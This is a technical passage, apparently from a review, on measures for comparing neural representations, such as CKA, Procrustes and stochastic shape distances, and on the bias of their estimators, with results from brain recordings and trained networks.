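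This account explains why CKA squares the variances. Amplifying a low-variance feature takes large weights, which are discouraged when the penalty is only on the weights. The best readout of a feature is therefore proportional to its variance. In the shared-direction example, a target along the shared direction produces two identical readouts of strength 100, and their inner product is 10,000. A target along any of the 2,000 private directions produces a readout of strength 1 from one network and nothing from the other. The networks share nothing in 2,000 of the 2,001 directions, but the strong readouts dominate the average.

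CCA's penalty has the opposite effect. It limits the strength of the readout's output instead of its weights, so amplifying a faint feature adds no extra penalty and all directions count equally. The networks share one direction out of 1,001, so their score is 0.001.

An average can also hide disagreement about particular targets. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams therefore give the best and worst cases over all targets of length 1, which are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(K̃_X K̃_Y + K̃_Y K̃_X). For the original kernels of network A and the network with the mixed neuron w, these eigenvalues are 0.60 and −0.10. The negative value means that for some targets the two readouts point in opposite directions, even though the networks' CKA is 0.5.

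### Counting shared dimensions

The same framework includes a measure called the effective number of shared dimensions (ENSD), which uses a weight penalty that depends on how each network's variance is spread. Comparing a network with itself gives its participation ratio, a continuous count of the dimensions that carry its variance:

R = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here the λᵢ are the kernel's eigenvalues. If n of them are equal and the rest are zero, R = n. The ENSD gives sensible values for the small networks. Network B has two dimensions, A and B share one, and A and C share none.

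In the shared-direction example, each network has a participation ratio of 1,100²/11,000 = 110. The ENSD is CKA multiplied by the geometric mean of the two participation ratios, which gives 0.91 × 110 = 100. The networks share only one dimension, so the ENSD isn't a literal count of shared dimensions when a few directions are much stronger than the rest.

### GULP and the choice of penalty

GULP (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022), short for "GULP is Uniform Linear Probing", was designed around prediction. It rescales each network's responses to have a total variance of 1, then defines the distance as the largest gap between the two networks' ridge-regression predictions, over all targets of limited size. For any positive ridge penalty λ, the distance obeys the triangle inequality and is zero only between networks that differ by an orthogonal transformation. At λ = 0, it ignores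 every invertible linear transformation, as CCA does.

The formula that Boix-Adserà and colleagues derive and use doesn't quite match this definition, because it adds up the squared gaps over a full set of perpendicular targets instead of taking the largest gap. For networks A and C, as λ approaches zero, the largest gap is 1 but the formula gives √2. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams show that the formula is an average over random targets. It is never smaller than the largest gap, so a small GULP distance still guarantees similar predictions on every target of limited size.

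The penalty λ controls how much weak directions count. To compare it with CKA, we can compute the normalized agreement between readouts under GULP's penalty, taking 100 and 1 in the shared-direction example to be eigenvalues of XᵀX/M:

| λ | Normalized agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 (CCA) |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.72 |
| very large | 0.91 (CKA) |

At λ = 10 the agreement equals NBS, because this penalty shrinks the 100-to-1 ratio of variances to 10 to 1, as taking the square root does. This may help explain why Boix-Adserà and colleagues found a "surprisingly strong correlation" between GULP and the Procrustes distance across image-classification networks for some values of λ. The match depends on the variances, so no single λ makes GULP a shape distance.

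Partial whitening, which Williams and colleagues use to move between θ* and CCA, is closely related. Multiplying X by G_X^(−1/2) partially whitens it, and K̃_X is the kernel matrix of the result, up to a factor of 1/M. The penalty therefore determines how to process the activations, and a researcher can then compare the resulting kernels with either the Euclidean or the Bures distance.

### The assumption about targets

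The link to CKA requires a target's values to be uncorrelated across inputs, so that you can't predict the target for one picture from its value for another. Real tasks rarely meet this condition. For example, two photographs of the same dog have the same correct answer in most tasks.

Without this assumption, the average agreement is Tr[K̃_X K_z K̃_Y], where K_z is the matrix of average products between target values. Suppose a fraction p of the targets concern color and the rest concern size, all with equal strength. The normalized agreement between networks A and B, computed with the original kernels, is then √p. This is 0.71, the ordinary CKA, if the two kinds of target are equally common, and 0.95 if 90% of the targets concern color. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams suggest describing the targets with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have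 similar values. They give the formula and its limit for infinitely many inputs but leave the choice of distribution open.

Similar readouts also don't imply similar internal organization. Network B and its rotated copy support exactly the same readouts under a penalty of this form, although their individual neurons differ. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) makes this criticism of RSA, CKA and the Procrustes distance, and argues for also examining how neurons are organized within each population.

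### The Procrustes distance and readouts

The Procrustes distance isn't an average over readouts, but it limits how different the readouts can be. Let D be the average decoding distance, the square root of the average squared difference between the two networks' readouts. By the same calculation as before, D = ‖K̃_X − K̃_Y‖. Let P be the Procrustes distance between the activation matrices after the processing that the penalty requires, and rescale so that both kernels have a trace of 1. The bound in Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams then becomes

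P⁴ / R ≤ D² ≤ (4P² − P⁴) / R

where R is the participation ratio of the difference K̃_X − K̃_Y. Since this difference can have negative eigenvalues, the formula for R uses singular values instead. When the two traces are equal, R is at least 2.

The proof uses the duality theorem, by which P is the Bures distance between the kernels, and the two inequalities that related NBS to CKA_½. If T is the nuclear norm of the difference between the kernels, those inequalities imply

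P² ≤ T and T² ≤ 4 − 4NBS² = 4P² − P⁴

By the definition of the participation ratio, T = √R · D. Substituting this into both inequalities gives the bound.

A small P therefore forces a small D. If P = 0.1, D can't exceed 0.14, whatever the value of R. The converse weakens as R grows:

| Participation ratio R | Largest P compatible with D = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 1.41, the maximum |

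When R is 400, two networks can have an average decoding distance of only 0.1 and still have nothing in common. In the shared-direction example, R is 2,000, D is 0.04 and P is 1.35. Networks A and C also share almost nothing by the Procrustes distance, but for them R is 2 and both D and P are 1.41.

Part of this difference comes from the scale of the readouts. When a network spreads a fixed total variance over many directions, its readout for a typical target is weak, and two weak readouts can't be far apart. Two networks that each have 1,000 equally strong directions, with none in common, have a D of only 0.045, although their CKA is 0. A small D is therefore good evidence of similar readouts only if the readouts are much larger than D.

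A small P also doesn't guarantee a high CKA. Suppose two networks share 9,900 directions of variance 1, and each has one private direction of variance 100. Their NBS is 0.99, so P is only 0.14, and the difference between their readouts, D, is 0.014. But the readouts are so weak that D is as large as the typical readout, and CKA is 0.50. This can happen because the bound limits only the absolute difference between readouts, and CKA measures agreement relative to their size.

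### Does near-perfect CKA imply a small Procrustes distance?

A lemma in *Contravariance Theory* seems at first to contradict the weak converse. It shows that if the CKA of two networks is close enough to 1, a single rescaling and an orthogonal transformation will bring their activations close together. Rescale X so that K_X and K_Y have equal Frobenius norms. The lemma then implies

P² ≤ √(2r(1 − CKA)) · ‖K_Y‖

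where r is the rank of K_X − K_Y after the rescaling. As CKA approaches 1, the right side approaches 0 if r and ‖K_Y‖ stay fixed.

Both results start from the inequality P² ≤ T. The participation-ratio bound converts T to a Frobenius norm with the factor √R, and the lemma uses √r, which is at least as large. So the lemma also weakens as the dimension grows, and how near "near-perfect" has to be depends on r. The shared-direction example shows how slowly the limit can take effect. If we reduce the variance of the 1,000 private directions and leave the shared direction at 100, the scores become:

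| Variance of each private direction | Private share of total variance | CKA | NBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 9% | 0.99999 | 0.91 |

Both scores approach 1, as the lemma requires. But two networks can have a CKA of 0.999 even when each has half of its variance in directions the other lacks. The lemma's bound is exact in every row of this table, so CKA, the rank and the norm alone cannot give a better guarantee.

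*Contravariance Theory* adds that the squared Procrustes distance shrinks faster, in proportion to 1 − CKA, if the rank is fixed and the nonzero eigenvalues can't become arbitrarily small. That condition excludes networks like these, because the eigenvalues of their private directions approach zero. For wide layers with many weak directions, you can infer little about the Procrustes distance from a reported CKA of 0.9 or even 0.99.

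### Optimizing one score and watching the others

These examples are artificial, and real recordings might not contain enough weak but important directions for the difference to matter. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, tested this on five sets of electrode recordings from monkey brains. They started with random noise the same size as a recording and used gradient descent to adjust it until its similarity to the recording, by one chosen score, was close to 1. During this process, they checked how well a linear classifier could read the task's variables from the adjusted noise, and how much the noise had captured of each principal component of the recording, from the strongest to the weakest.

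With every score, the noise came to match the strongest component first. With an angular version of the Procrustes distance, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 with 1 meaning identical, it then matched weaker components at much lower scores than with CKA. When Cloos and colleagues gave the components of a two-dimensional dataset equal variance, this difference largely disappeared. They could also predict the order and timing of the matches well from random Gaussian data with the same variance in each component as the neural recordings. So the behavior depends mainly on how the variance is distributed across components.

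Some of the weak components mattered for the task. In one experiment, monkeys watched colored moving dots and had to attend to either their color or their motion. Noise optimized for CKA with recordings from a region that helps direct eye movements reached a score near 1, but the attended feature could not be decoded from it as accurately as from the recordings. Unregularized linear regression had the same problem.

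Cloos and colleagues also derived how much each score falls when noise of equal variance replaces one principal component. If λ_k is the variance of that component, then approximately

1 − CKA = λ_k² / Σλᵢ² and 1 − NBS = λ_k / Σλᵢ

The loss is quadratic in the component's variance for CKA and linear for NBS. The measured scores on all five recordings followed these curves closely. Taking the angle changes the sensitivity again, because the arccos is very steep near 1. For a dataset with two components, replacing the weaker one gives:

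| Weaker component's share of variance | CKA | Angular CKA | NBS | Angular Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.988 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 1% | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The angular scores in this table are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Comparing raw CKA with the angular Procrustes score therefore mixes two effects, the choice of norm and the use of an angle. Using angular CKA instead removes part of the gap. In the recordings too, Cloos and colleagues found that angular CKA was more sensitive to weak components than raw CKA, but it remains less sensitive than the angular Procrustes score.

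To see which combinations of scores are possible, Cloos and colleagues optimized two scores at once toward different targets. On the eye-movement recordings, a high angular Procrustes score always came with a high CKA, but a high CKA was compatible with a wide range of Procrustes scores. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams regard their bound as a formal version of this observation. The example with an NBS of 0.99 and a CKA of 0.50 is an exception. The pattern holds only when the strongest directions account for a substantial share of the total variance, so that a network can't match most of the variance without matching them. In that example, the strongest direction accounts for only 1%.

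No single threshold marked a good score. In a recording from the prefrontal cortex, the score at which the optimized noise carried 90% of the task information ranged from less than 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. For the angular Procrustes score, it was about 0.5 in that recording and about 0.8 in the eye-movement recordings. So a Procrustes score of 0.6 can't be ranked against a CKA of 0.9, and even two Procrustes scores may mean different things if they come from different datasets.

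These experiments used optimized noise rather than trained networks, so they show which scores can occur together, but not how often they do. A network trained on a task may be unlikely to match only a recording's strongest component. The order in which the noise came to match the components also depends partly on the optimization method, as Cloos and colleagues acknowledge. The formulas for replacing a component avoid this second problem because they involve no optimization.

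## How can a distance take noisy responses into account?

The distances described so far assume that a network always gives the same response to the same input. Biological neurons don't, and Duong and colleagues report in *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* that the variance of a neuron's response to a stimulus is often larger than its mean. Some artificial networks also contain deliberate noise. One option is to treat the noise as an error to remove and compare only the mean responses, as *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* does, but this discards information about what a later stage can read out.

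Suppose two networks, D and E, each have two neurons and receive a red picture and a blue picture many times. The noise in their responses is Gaussian and independent between the two neurons.

| | Network D | Network E |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response to red | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Mean response to blue | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Standard deviation of the first neuron | 1 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of the second neuron | 0.5 | 1 |
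| Colors that the best readout identifies correctly | 84% | 98% |

D and E have identical means, so the Procrustes distance between their means is zero. They also have the same total amount of noise, but D's noise is strongest along the direction that distinguishes red from blue, while most of E's noise lies in a direction unrelated to color.

### From points to distributions

In a noisy network, each probe input produces a probability distribution of responses instead of a single point. To compare two such networks, Duong and colleagues apply one orthogonal transformation to all of the second network's responses, measure the distance between the two networks' distributions for each input, and take the root mean square of these distances over the inputs. Their stochastic shape distance is the smallest root mean square over all orthogonal transformations.

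All inputs must share the same transformation. If each input had its own, we could turn every mean response to point in any direction, and the distance would no longer depend on how the responses to different inputs are arranged.

The distance between distributions has to be a metric that orthogonal transformations preserve, so that the proof of the triangle inequality for P still applies. The distance should also depend on how far apart two responses are when the noise vanishes. This rules out the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite between any two different noise-free responses, and the total variation distance, which is the same constant however far apart they are.

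The 2-Wasserstein distance has both properties. For Gaussian responses it splits into a part for the means and a part for the noise, which gives

d²(X, Y) = min (1/M) Σₘ [ ‖μ_X,m − μ_Y,m Q‖² + B²(Σ_X,m, QᵀΣ_Y,m Q) ]

Here μ and Σ are the mean and the noise covariance of each network's responses to input m, and the minimum is over all orthogonal matrices Q. The formula still needs Q because the Bures distance B is applied here to neuron-by-neuron covariance matrices rather than kernel matrices. If there is no noise and the means are centered, d is the Procrustes distance divided by √M.

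For D and E, the best alignment leaves the neurons as they are. The means then contribute nothing, and the noise contributes (1 − 0.5)² + (0.5 − 1)² = 0.5 for each input, so the distance is √0.5 ≈ 0.71.

If the responses aren't Gaussian, the formula still gives a metric on the means and covariances, but it is no longer the Wasserstein distance and can't detect other differences in the noise. Estimating the true Wasserstein distance from samples is rarely practical, because the error shrinks only as s^(−1/N) for s samples and N neurons. With ten neurons, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many samples.

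### Weighting the means against the noise

Duong and colleagues separate the two parts by multiplying the term for the means by a weight β between 0 and 2, and the term for the noise covariances by 2 − β. (They call the weight α, the letter used earlier for partial whitening.) At β = 2 the distance depends only on the means, at β = 1 it is the Wasserstein version, and at β = 0 it depends only on the covariances.

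The distance can be zero at both extremes of β but positive in between. For D and E, it is zero at β = 2 because the means match, and zero at β = 0 because rotating E by 90° makes the covariances match. No single rotation matches both, so the distance at β = 1 is 0.71. In general, the squared distance at β = 1 is at least the average of the squared distances at the two extremes, and it exceeds this average when no single alignment is best for both the means and the noise.

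Duong and colleagues tested this on 99 artificial networks with two neurons and five inputs. The mean responses were the same in every network, while the strength and correlation of the noise varied over a grid of 9 by 11 values. They then rotated each network at random. A two-dimensional map based on the distances at β = 1 recovered the grid, but maps based on β = 2, β = 0, CKA or RSA did not.

They also tried a version of RSA that uses the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to differences between mean responses in directions where the noise is strong. It failed as well, because the mean responses lay on a straight line. In that case, if every input has the same noise, changing that noise multiplies all the Mahalanobis distances by the same factor, which RSA's correlation ignores. Noise-aware distances of this kind measure how well one system separates two inputs. *A Flow Matching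 Framework for Neural Representational Dissimilarity* (2026) derives several of them from a single definition. A stochastic shape distance instead compares the noise of two systems in response to the same input.

### Computing the alignment

The Bures distance is itself a minimum over orthogonal matrices, B = min ‖Σ_X^(1/2) − UΣ_Y^(1/2)‖, so the full problem has one matrix Q for the whole network and one matrix U for each input. Duong and colleagues solve for them in turn:

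1. Keep Q fixed and find the best U for each input. Each of these is an ordinary Procrustes problem.
2. Keep the U matrices fixed. For each network, stack the mean responses and the square roots of the covariances into one tall matrix, and solve a single Procrustes problem for Q.
3. Repeat until the distance stops falling.

No step can increase the distance, but the procedure may stop at an alignment that isn't the best one, and the computed distance is then too large.

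Each input adds N + 1 rows to the tall matrix instead of one, so a round takes on the order of MN³ operations. With 2,000 inputs and 100 neurons, that is roughly 100 times as many operations as P requires. Duong and colleagues report that comparing a pair of networks takes a few seconds on one processor core.

### The energy distance

The energy distance avoids the Gaussian assumption. For responses X and Y from the two networks to the same input, with X′ and Y′ as independent repeats, its square is

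E‖X − Y‖^q − ½E‖X − X′‖^q − ½E‖Y − Y′‖^q

where E is the average over the noise and q lies between 0 and 2. It measures how much further apart responses from different networks are than repeated responses from the same network. At q = 2 it would reduce to the distance between the means, so Duong and colleagues use q = 1.

If one neuron responds with +1 or −1 at random and another has a Gaussian response with mean 0 and variance 1, the Gaussian formula gives a distance of zero between them, because their means and variances match. The energy distance between them is 0.32.

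Finding the best alignment requires solving a series of weighted Procrustes problems. Because the distance is estimated from random samples, the estimate can violate the triangle inequality or be negative. Duong and colleagues therefore propose replacing the table of estimated distances with the closest table that obeys the metric axioms. This takes a lot of computation for large collections, since the distances among 1,800 networks must satisfy about 2.9 billion triangle inequalities.

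### Noise in the mouse visual cortex

Duong and colleagues applied the Gaussian version to recordings from the primary visual cortex of 31 mice. The mice saw 6 gratings (striped patterns) and 119 natural scenes, each 50 times. The recordings contained 19 to 110 neurons, so the researchers reduced each recording to 19 principal components.

The mice differed about as much in their noise as in their mean responses, and the two kinds of difference were only weakly correlated, so comparing mean responses alone would have missed much of the variation between animals. The distances based on noise were larger than those based on means for gratings, but smaller for natural scenes.

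Some of this may come from the design of the experiment. A covariance matrix for 19 components has 190 separate entries, which are hard to estimate from 50 repeats, and estimation errors make two animals' noise look more different than it is. Duong and colleagues reduced this problem by blending each covariance with the identity matrix. The reversal between gratings and scenes may also come from the different sizes of the two sets. A rotation in 19 dimensions can align the mean responses to 6 gratings much more closely than those to 119 scenes, so the distances between means should be smaller for the gratings in any case.

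### Predicting how a network was trained

The largest test used variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE's encoder turns each image into a Gaussian distribution over a few latent variables, and its decoder reconstructs the image from a sample of that distribution. Because the encoder's output is Gaussian, the Gaussian formula is exact. Duong and colleagues computed the distances for all 1.6 million pairs of 1,800 VAEs, which an earlier study had trained on synthetic images of simple shapes. The VAEs covered six variants of the training objective, six strengths of regularization and 50 random seeds, and each had ten latent variables.

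They then predicted each network's attributes from those of its nearest neighbors and checked the predictions on networks they had set aside. This worked for most attributes, including the random seed, which guessing would get right 2% of the time. For the combination of objective and regularization strength, which guessing would get right 2.8% of the time, many predictions were more accurate when the distance included the noise than when it used only the means.

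Combining means and noise also improved many predictions of disentanglement, the degree to which each latent variable represents a single property of the image, such as position. One reason may be that a VAE's noise is usually independent across latent variables. A rotation-invariant distance between means doesn't depend on whether a property is represented by one latent variable or spread across several, but the orientation of the noise can help identify the latent variables' axes.

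The energy distance usually predicted only as well as the distance between means, and sometimes worse. Duong and colleagues drew just 64 samples per image for it and suggest that more might help. So the evidence for including noise comes mainly from the Gaussian version, tested on networks whose noise is Gaussian by construction.

Training also changed the main source of the distance between VAEs from their noise to their means. Duong and colleagues found the same in several hundred more VAEs trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. They point out a similar pattern in the mice, whose responses differed mostly in noise for gratings and mostly in means for natural scenes. This resemblance is only suggestive, because the number of gratings differed from the number of scenes.

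### Adding noise to a deterministic network

A deterministic network also gives a distribution of responses if we add random noise to its input. Duong and colleagues used this to study Patch-Gaussian augmentation, a training method that adds noise to a random patch of each image to make a classifier more robust. They trained 339 image classifiers: three for each combination of 16 patch widths and 7 noise levels, plus three without augmentation. They added noise to each of 2,000 test images 1,000 times and compared the responses in a layer of 100 neurons.

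The distances based on covariances gave clearly different maps of the networks from those based on means. With very weak test noise, the covariance map sometimes arranged the networks in a grid by patch width and training noise. When the noise is weak, the covariance measures how strongly the network reacts to small changes in an image, which is what the augmentation is meant to alter. The maps at β = 1 looked more like the maps for means. For weak noise this is expected, because the covariance term shrinks in proportion to the noise variance while the term for the means hardly changes. A researcher interested in the noise may therefore have to give the covariance term more weight than the Wasserstein distance does.

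### Activity that unfolds over time

The activity of a brain region or a recurrent network changes over time, even if the input doesn't. The simplest way to compare two such systems is to treat each time step as a separate input. P then compares their average trajectories, but the result doesn't show whether a trajectory comes from the system's internal connections or its external input. *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry* uses stochastic shape distances to separate the two. In a linear system, external input shifts the mean without affecting the covariance, so if two systems receive the same noise, a difference in their covariances must come from their internal dynamics.

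This fails if the incoming noise differs too. Consider two neurons whose activity follows

x(t) = 0.9x(t − 1) + 0.1 + noise of variance 0.19

y(t) = 0.5y(t − 1) + 0.5 + noise of variance 0.75

If both neurons start with a mean and a variance of 1, they keep these values at every step, so P and the stochastic shape distance are both zero, even though the correlation between successive steps is 0.9 for the first neuron and 0.5 for the second.

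Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances*, propose a causal optimal transport distance that includes these correlations. They replace the separate covariances with one large matrix C that covers all neurons at all time steps, and factor it as C = LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above the diagonal. Each column of L describes how the noise arriving at one step affects activity at that step and later. The squared Bures term becomes

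min ‖L_X − L_Y diag(R₁, …, R_T)‖²

where each R is an orthogonal matrix that acts only on the noise of its own time step. For two steps of the example above, the distance is 0.59.

The ordinary Bures distance between the large matrices would allow transformations that mix noise from different times. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues show why this matters with two neurons that both end at a random value with standard deviation σ. One makes a tiny random move of size ε at the first step and then amplifies it, while the other stays at zero until the last step. The first neuron's early activity reveals where it will end, and the second's does not. P is zero, and both the stochastic shape distance and the ordinary Wasserstein distance are only ε. The causal distance is √(2σ² + ε²), which stays large however small ε becomes. (The paper prints √(σ² + ε²), because of a slip in the factorization of the first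 matrix.)

A simulation of the motor cortex gave a similar result. One system prepared a movement and then carried it out, and the other contained only the movement. As the preparatory activity became weaker, P and the stochastic shape distance approached zero, but the causal distance leveled off. The distance from dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), an earlier method that fits a linear model to each system's dynamics and compares the models, also leveled off. But DSA doesn't distinguish systems with different noise levels, and it can fail if the researcher chooses its two settings badly.

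Nejatbakhsh and colleagues also compared two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. They used ten prompts, such as "bird" and "car", and generated three sets of 60 trajectories for each prompt and version. With the causal distance, sets for the same prompt were closer together than sets for different prompts, and the pattern was similar in both versions. P and DSA showed no such structure. The average trajectories for different prompts looked almost the same when decoded into pictures. The stochastic shape distance also worked, so this experiment shows that including noise helps, but it doesn't show that including correlations over time helps further.

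The causal distance uses only means and covariances, and the covariance matrix grows quickly. With 100 neurons and 50 time steps, it has 5,000 rows and columns. Later methods compare summaries of the dynamics instead. *A Spectral-Grassmann Wasserstein metric for operator representations of dynamical systems* (2025) represents each system by an operator that describes how it evolves, and uses optimal transport to match the components of two operators. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) discusses a faster version of DSA that compares only the eigenvalues or singular values of such operators. According to the paper, the eigenvalue comparison should be less sensitive when two systems have different dynamics but the same eigenvalues.

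## How much data does a reliable distance need?

Probe inputs are usually a sample from a larger class, such as natural photographs, and the neurons in a brain recording are a sample too. Distances are usually estimated from such data with a plug-in estimate, which puts sample averages into the formula for the true distance. This estimate can make unrelated networks look alike when there are too few inputs, and identical populations look different when there are too few neurons.

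### Overfitting the rotation

P and θ* depend on the best orthogonal transformation, which has N(N − 1)/2 parameters for two networks with N neurons each, or 4,950 for 100 neurons. With few inputs, the transformation can fit coincidences in the sample, which makes the distance too small.

Suppose two networks, each with a huge number of neurons, respond at random to four pictures. Random points in so many dimensions are almost equally far apart, so each network's four responses form a nearly regular tetrahedron. A rotation can line up any two regular tetrahedra of the same size. The two networks therefore look almost identical, although their responses are unrelated.

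The formula for P leads to the same conclusion, because it uses the nuclear norm of XᵀCY/M, the sample cross-covariance between the two networks' neurons. For unrelated networks the true cross-covariance is zero, but the sample version contains random errors. The nuclear norm sums the singular values, which are never negative, so these errors add up instead of canceling. In *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues show that the nuclear norm is the only term that is hard to estimate, because the plug-in estimates of the networks' total variances are unbiased and converge quickly.

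They also work out an example in which every neuron responds to every input with +1 or −1 at random. The true value of cos θ* is 0. When N is large and M is much larger, the plug-in estimate is

(8/3π)√(N/M) ≈ 0.85√(N/M)

With 100 neurons and 1,000 inputs, the two networks appear to have a similarity of about 0.27. Reducing the apparent similarity to 0.05 takes about 28,800 inputs.

### How the error grows with the number of neurons

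Pospisil and colleagues prove an upper bound that covers every pair of networks whose neurons have a maximum response. It limits the error in the squared Procrustes distance, divided by the number of neurons. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound and the example compare as follows:

| | Error per neuron | Inputs needed if N doubles | Inputs needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound for all pairs | N/√M | 4 times as many | 4 times as many |
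| Random ±1 responses | √(N/M) | 2 times as many | 4 times as many |

The worst case lies between the two rows, so going from 100 neurons to 200 might require two to four times as many inputs to keep the same worst-case accuracy.

The upper bound is too loose for choosing M directly. Suppose there are 100 neurons with a maximum response of 1, and we want an error per neuron of at most 0.1. In the example, where the true squared distance per neuron is 2, reaching that error takes 28,800 inputs, but the upper bound guarantees it only with about 21 million.

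### Trading bias for variance

Pospisil and colleagues propose a less biased estimator that starts from quantities that are easy to estimate without bias. One is the sum of the squared singular values of the true cross-covariance. To estimate it, they multiply the inner product of X's responses to two different inputs by the inner product of Y's responses to the same two inputs, then average over all such pairs. For unrelated networks, the positive and negative products cancel on average. Longer chains of different inputs estimate the sums of the fourth, sixth and higher even powers of the singular values.

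The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values themselves, so the estimator has to recover it from these sums:

1. Let x stand for a squared singular value, so that the singular value is √x.
2. Approximate √x by a polynomial, γ₀ + γ₁x + γ₂x² + …
3. Combine the estimated sums using the same coefficients.

A polynomial with larger high-order terms can follow √x more closely, which reduces the bias, but estimates of high powers vary greatly between samples. The researcher sets a limit on the bias, and the procedure finds the coefficients that give the smallest worst-case error within that limit. It also produces a confidence interval that accounts for both the remaining bias and the variance. In simulations, the 95% intervals missed the true value 2.3% of the time, so they were somewhat wider than necessary.

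### Mouse neurons and ResNet-50

Pospisil and colleagues tested the estimator on seven recordings from the visual cortex of different mice, each of which saw about 2,800 natural images twice. The neurons' responses were very noisy, so the researchers kept the 80 neurons with the clearest responses in each recording and compared groups of 40 from the same animal.

They first created cases where the true similarity was known, using 400 images. To make the true similarity 0, they compared two groups of neurons that had seen different images. The new estimator gave values near 0, while the plug-in estimate was too high. To make the true similarity 1, they compared one group's responses to two showings of the same images. The plug-in estimate was accurate, but the new estimator was too low, with confidence intervals that covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

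For different groups that saw the same 400 images, the new estimator gave values near 0.5, again with very wide intervals. With all 2,800 images, the true similarity was most likely between 0.25 and 0.75, which corresponds to a shape distance between 41° and 76°. That is a wide range for an experiment with this many images and only 40 neurons in each group.

Artificial networks let researchers check the estimates against an almost exact answer. Pospisil and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50, an image classifier, using 100 of the 2,048 neurons in the layer before the output. They took the similarity over 432,064 images as the truth. With few images, the plug-in estimate was up to three times too high, and this bias shrank slowly as images were added. The new estimator was closer on average but varied more.

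They then repeated the comparison with 1,000 random selections of 100 neurons. The plug-in estimate was less biased for selections with a higher participation ratio, a measure of dimensionality, with a correlation of −0.31. This could confound a comparison of training methods. If one method produces lower-dimensional representations, its networks may look more similar to each other only because the estimate is more biased. A correlation of −0.31 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in bias, so other factors also affected it. The direction of the effect is also hard to predict, because in the example with random ±1 responses, bias increases with the number of dimensions.

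### Too few neurons

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, study the effect of recording only some of a population's neurons. They begin with a widely used version of CKA that already corrects for the limited number of inputs. If the true participation ratios are R_X and R_Y, this version gives approximately

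CKA / √((1 + (R_X − 1)/N_X)(1 + (R_Y − 1)/N_Y))

CKA estimated from a sample of neurons is too low whenever the participation ratios are above 1. For two identical populations with a participation ratio of 100, recording 50 neurons from each gives a CKA of 0.34 instead of 1. Recording 1,000 from each gives 0.91.

CKA is too low when few neurons are sampled because its denominator, which compares each network with itself, includes terms that pair a neuron with itself. These terms are large because every neuron is perfectly correlated with itself. The numerator compares neurons from different networks, so it has no such terms. Chun and colleagues leave out the self-pairs. Their estimate depends much less on the number of neurons, though it still has a small bias because CKA divides by a square root. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) find in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with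 Limited Neurons* that CCA is also too low when few neurons are sampled, and they propose a way to remove the effect.

Chun and colleagues tested their correction on recordings from two monkeys that viewed thousands of photographs. About 1,000 electrodes in each monkey covered V1, V4 and IT, three successive stages of visual processing. When they compared two separate sets of electrodes from the same region of the same monkey, the true CKA should have been 1 on average. The corrected estimate was close to 1 even with few electrodes, while the standard estimates were far too low.

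Between the two monkeys, the corrected CKA was about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. Two image classifiers also matched V1 better than IT, but this does not necessarily make them poor models of IT. Relative to the similarity between monkeys, they matched all three regions about equally well.

### When more data can lead to two different answers

The uncorrected CKA between two matrices of independent random numbers is approximately

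1/√((1 + M/N_X)(1 + M/N_Y))

With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons in each network, this score is 0.5. It falls toward 0 as inputs are added, because the particular neurons in the two samples are unrelated, and rises toward 1 as neurons are added, because the populations they come from are statistically identical. Either limit is reasonable, depending on whether the goal is to compare the sampled neurons or the populations.

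A researcher therefore has to decide whether to treat the neurons as the whole system or as a sample from a larger one. Treating them as the whole system is natural for an artificial network with every neuron available, but a brain recording is usually treated as a sample. Xiong and colleagues point out that the limit of CKA can depend on the order in which the numbers of inputs and neurons increase, and they study a distance that avoids this.

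### The centered kernel distance

The centered kernel distance (CKD) is the average decoding distance for a penalty on the weights alone. With each kernel divided by its number of neurons, the plug-in version is

CKD = (1/M) · ‖K_X/N_X − K_Y/N_Y‖

For the three small networks, CKD is 0.18 from A to B, 0.18 from B to C and 0.35 from A to C, so B is exactly halfway between the others. Unlike CKA, CKD depends on the overall strength of the responses.

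Squaring the norm splits CKD² into three parts: X compared with itself, plus Y compared with itself, minus twice X compared with Y. Each part is an average of products over pairs of inputs and pairs of neurons. The plug-in estimate is biased because some pairs contain the same input or the same neuron twice. Xiong and colleagues combine Chun and colleagues' correction for neurons with an earlier one for inputs, so that every remaining product uses different inputs and different neurons. Each product then has the right value on average, so the whole estimate is unbiased. It also has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator that makes no further assumptions about the data.

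### Why squared P and CKA have no unbiased estimator

Xiong and colleagues prove that no one can build such an estimator for CKA or the squared Procrustes distance when the neurons are a sample. In terms of the color and size neurons used earlier, the proof goes as follows. Every neuron in the first network responds only to color. In the second network, a fraction p of the neurons respond only to color and the rest only to size. All responses have a variance of 1, and P is normalized for the numbers of inputs and neurons. The true values are

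- CKA = p/√(p² + (1 − p)²)
- P² = 2 − 2√p
- CKD² = 2(1 − p)²

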